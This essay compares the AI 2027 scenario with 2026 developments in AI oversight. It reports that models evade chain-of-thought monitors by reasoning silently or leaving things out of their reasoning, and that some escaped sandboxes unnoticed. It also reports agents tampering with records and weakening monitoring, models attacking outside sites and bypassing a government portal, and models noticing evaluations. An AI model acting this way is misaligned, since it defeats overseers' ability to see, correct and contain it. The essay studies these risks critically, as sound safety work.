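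One of AISI's tests measures how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve at most problems that take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute problems. Monitors read a model's written reasoning, so a model that can do this much work silently leaves them much less evidence. But Agent-4's plans in the scenario, which include sabotaging alignment research and designing its own successor, would take far more thought than a math problem. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

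In another test, researchers told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models were bad at this and treated the weakness as reassuring. AISI later found that recent models were better at it than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit things, the test doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

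AISI also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. This is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and even that version refused to try in 64 percent of runs. If refusals count as failures, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

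OpenAI's own research suggests that the decline is a by-product of ordinary progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text, the skill taught in the first stage of training, were also better at reasoning without writing it out. Training by reward and training on other models' text could both improve models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

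In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up neuralese and builds a model whose thoughts people can read. If Wang and colleagues are right, this might not be enough, because a model without neuralese could still do much of its important thinking silently. Elaris Labs, which keeps its models' reasoning readable in Veld's follow-up scenario, would have the same problem.

OpenAI has already caught its agents doing things that OpenBrain's safety team could only suspect. Some tried to tamper with records of their own work or to weaken the monitoring of jobs inside the company. According to 凤凰网, their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with it. Evidence that clear about Agent-4 might well have ended the argument at OpenBrain. The evidence on readable reasoning therefore leaves the scenario's claim open. Staff can often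 still see what a model intends, but the trend is in the direction AI 2027 predicted.

### Looking inside the models

Written reasoning would matter less if staff could read a model's internal activity directly. OpenBrain's tools for this are good enough to make the safety team suspicious of Agent-4 but too weak to prove anything.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, used to aim mainly for a full account of their mechanisms, but this has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team had shifted over the previous year toward research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

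One reason Lindsey gives is the team's worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that Claude and other models have hacked real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators often need to know what the model was thinking at the time. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

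AI 2027 assumed that nobody would learn in time to verify a model's goals by looking inside it, and this now looks like one of its safer assumptions, though newer methods are more encouraging. Anthropic can partly translate a model's internal activity into text and already runs monitors based on this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If false alarms are common, Anthropic's staff could start ignoring these monitors, as OpenBrain's staff ignore their lie detectors.

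### Judging whether a model is safe

OpenBrain's managers carry on because no one can prove that their models are dangerous. Anthropic at least writes down why it thinks its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument into numbered claims that outsiders can dispute. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. Anthropic bases the second claim partly on its experience with earlier models.

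METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Nikola Jurkovic had also worked on AI 2027's timelines forecast.

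They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety argument that depends on models having limited abilities weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so the company may not be able to use this argument for much longer.

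The reviewers were in much the same position as the OpenBrain staff who can't tell in April 2027 whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Suppose two successive models each misbehave 100 times, and monitors catch 80 cases with the first but only 40 with the second. The number of known incidents halves although the models' behavior hasn't improved.

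Tests before release have a similar weakness. In 96 percent of runs of one such test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. Kokotajlo raised the same worry in his exchange with Barak. This evidence strongly supports AI 2027's portrayal and appeared about six months before the equivalent events in the story.

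There is less evidence that staff defer to the models when judging safety. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical to have one leading AI model monitor another, and Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Both practices resemble OpenBrain's use of one model to check the next. But people at METR also criticized Anthropic's reasoning, so Claude's judgment wasn't final. Outsiders can't easily tell whether executives have begun to follow AI advice on strategy, as OpenBrain's do in the summer of 2027.

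### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced its first pause, a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July, an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company promised to secure its research environments, expand the monitoring of written reasoning and do more alignment research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was moving resources toward safety. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

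About a month later, on September 20, an internal research model also got out of its training environment. It found a gap in the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and stopped running them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with better alignment training.

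OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. It is unclear why the person who saw the alert didn't stop the run then. They may have assumed the automatic system had already stopped it.

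Up to 168 minutes passed between the escape and the manual stop. A delay like that would be much more dangerous with Agent-4, which thinks at about 50 times human speed, because each copy could do about 140 hours of human-speed thinking in that time.

OpenAI has made substantial changes since. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training without live internet access and a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, a copy of Agent-4 could still do about as much thinking as a human does in half an hour. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. Such a review would have helped OpenBrain's safety team, which raises its doubts when Agent-4 is already handling the company's security.

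OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any large reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation, as a goal.

The pauses only partly resemble the scenario's vote. OpenAI stopped without proof that its model was hostile. It also discarded the model, which OpenBrain does only in the slowdown ending, and it didn't need a government committee to make the decision.

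But OpenAI's decision was much easier than OpenBrain's. Its staff knew what the model had done, could name the faults in their own systems and could set conditions for starting again. OpenBrain has only indirect signs that Agent-4 is hiding its goals, and no one can say what repair would be good enough. OpenAI's model was also still in training, while Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research.

Pausing would also mean giving up more progress. At a progress multiplier of 50, OpenBrain does about as much research in eleven days as it would have done in a year and a half at the old human pace. An eleven-day pause would still shrink its lead over DeepCent by at most eleven days, but executives might find it hard to think of the pause as short when they were giving up that much progress.

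The race between the leading companies is a better test. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading American companies are at most two months apart, much closer than the scenario assumed. This didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing some of its work twice, for about 25 days in total, which is a large part of even a two-month lead. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety. This counts against the portrayal of leaders who won't give up any of their lead, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they thought China would take it.

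Some leaders of real AI companies have also asked for a slowdown, unlike anyone in charge of OpenBrain. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call.

Their companies have made fewer firm promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors do, when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company without such a commitment can still stop, as OpenAI did, but if its leaders were reluctant, worried employees would have no rule to cite and would have to write a memo, as OpenBrain's employees do.

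### Outside evaluators and the silo

OpenBrain confines full knowledge of its newest model to the silo, whereas real companies gave outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026. According to a Japanese press report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block publication of their analyses. The older terms of the October review did allow it to block publication, though it didn't redact anything.

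In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

OpenBrain gets around its promise to the British evaluators by counting only outside release as deployment. AISI's real tests also take place before deployment, so a company could in principle use a model internally for months before AISI saw it. Evaluators who work inside the company would be much harder to shut out this way.

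The public still learns less than the evaluators do. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research. METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether its conclusions depend on it, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

Companies have also disclosed some incidents themselves, though not always quickly. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions Claude took during tests and while Anthropic's staff were using it. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September.

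SE Gyges, a critic of AI 2027, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is close to worthless as a check because it has too few staff, isn't independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR works out of a research center that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and it acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to give up an audit.

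Gyges is right about authority, since METR's staff can report a problem but can't stop a training run. They have far less power than the scenario's Oversight Committee. They are closer to the scenario's whistleblower, except that they can publish their concerns without leaking a memo. That difference is significant because so much in the slowdown ending depends on the leak.

The evidence so far counts against the silo, which isn't due to exist until January 2027. But close competition gives companies a strong commercial reason to hide how they do their research, and they could still do so even if they let outsiders examine what their models can do.
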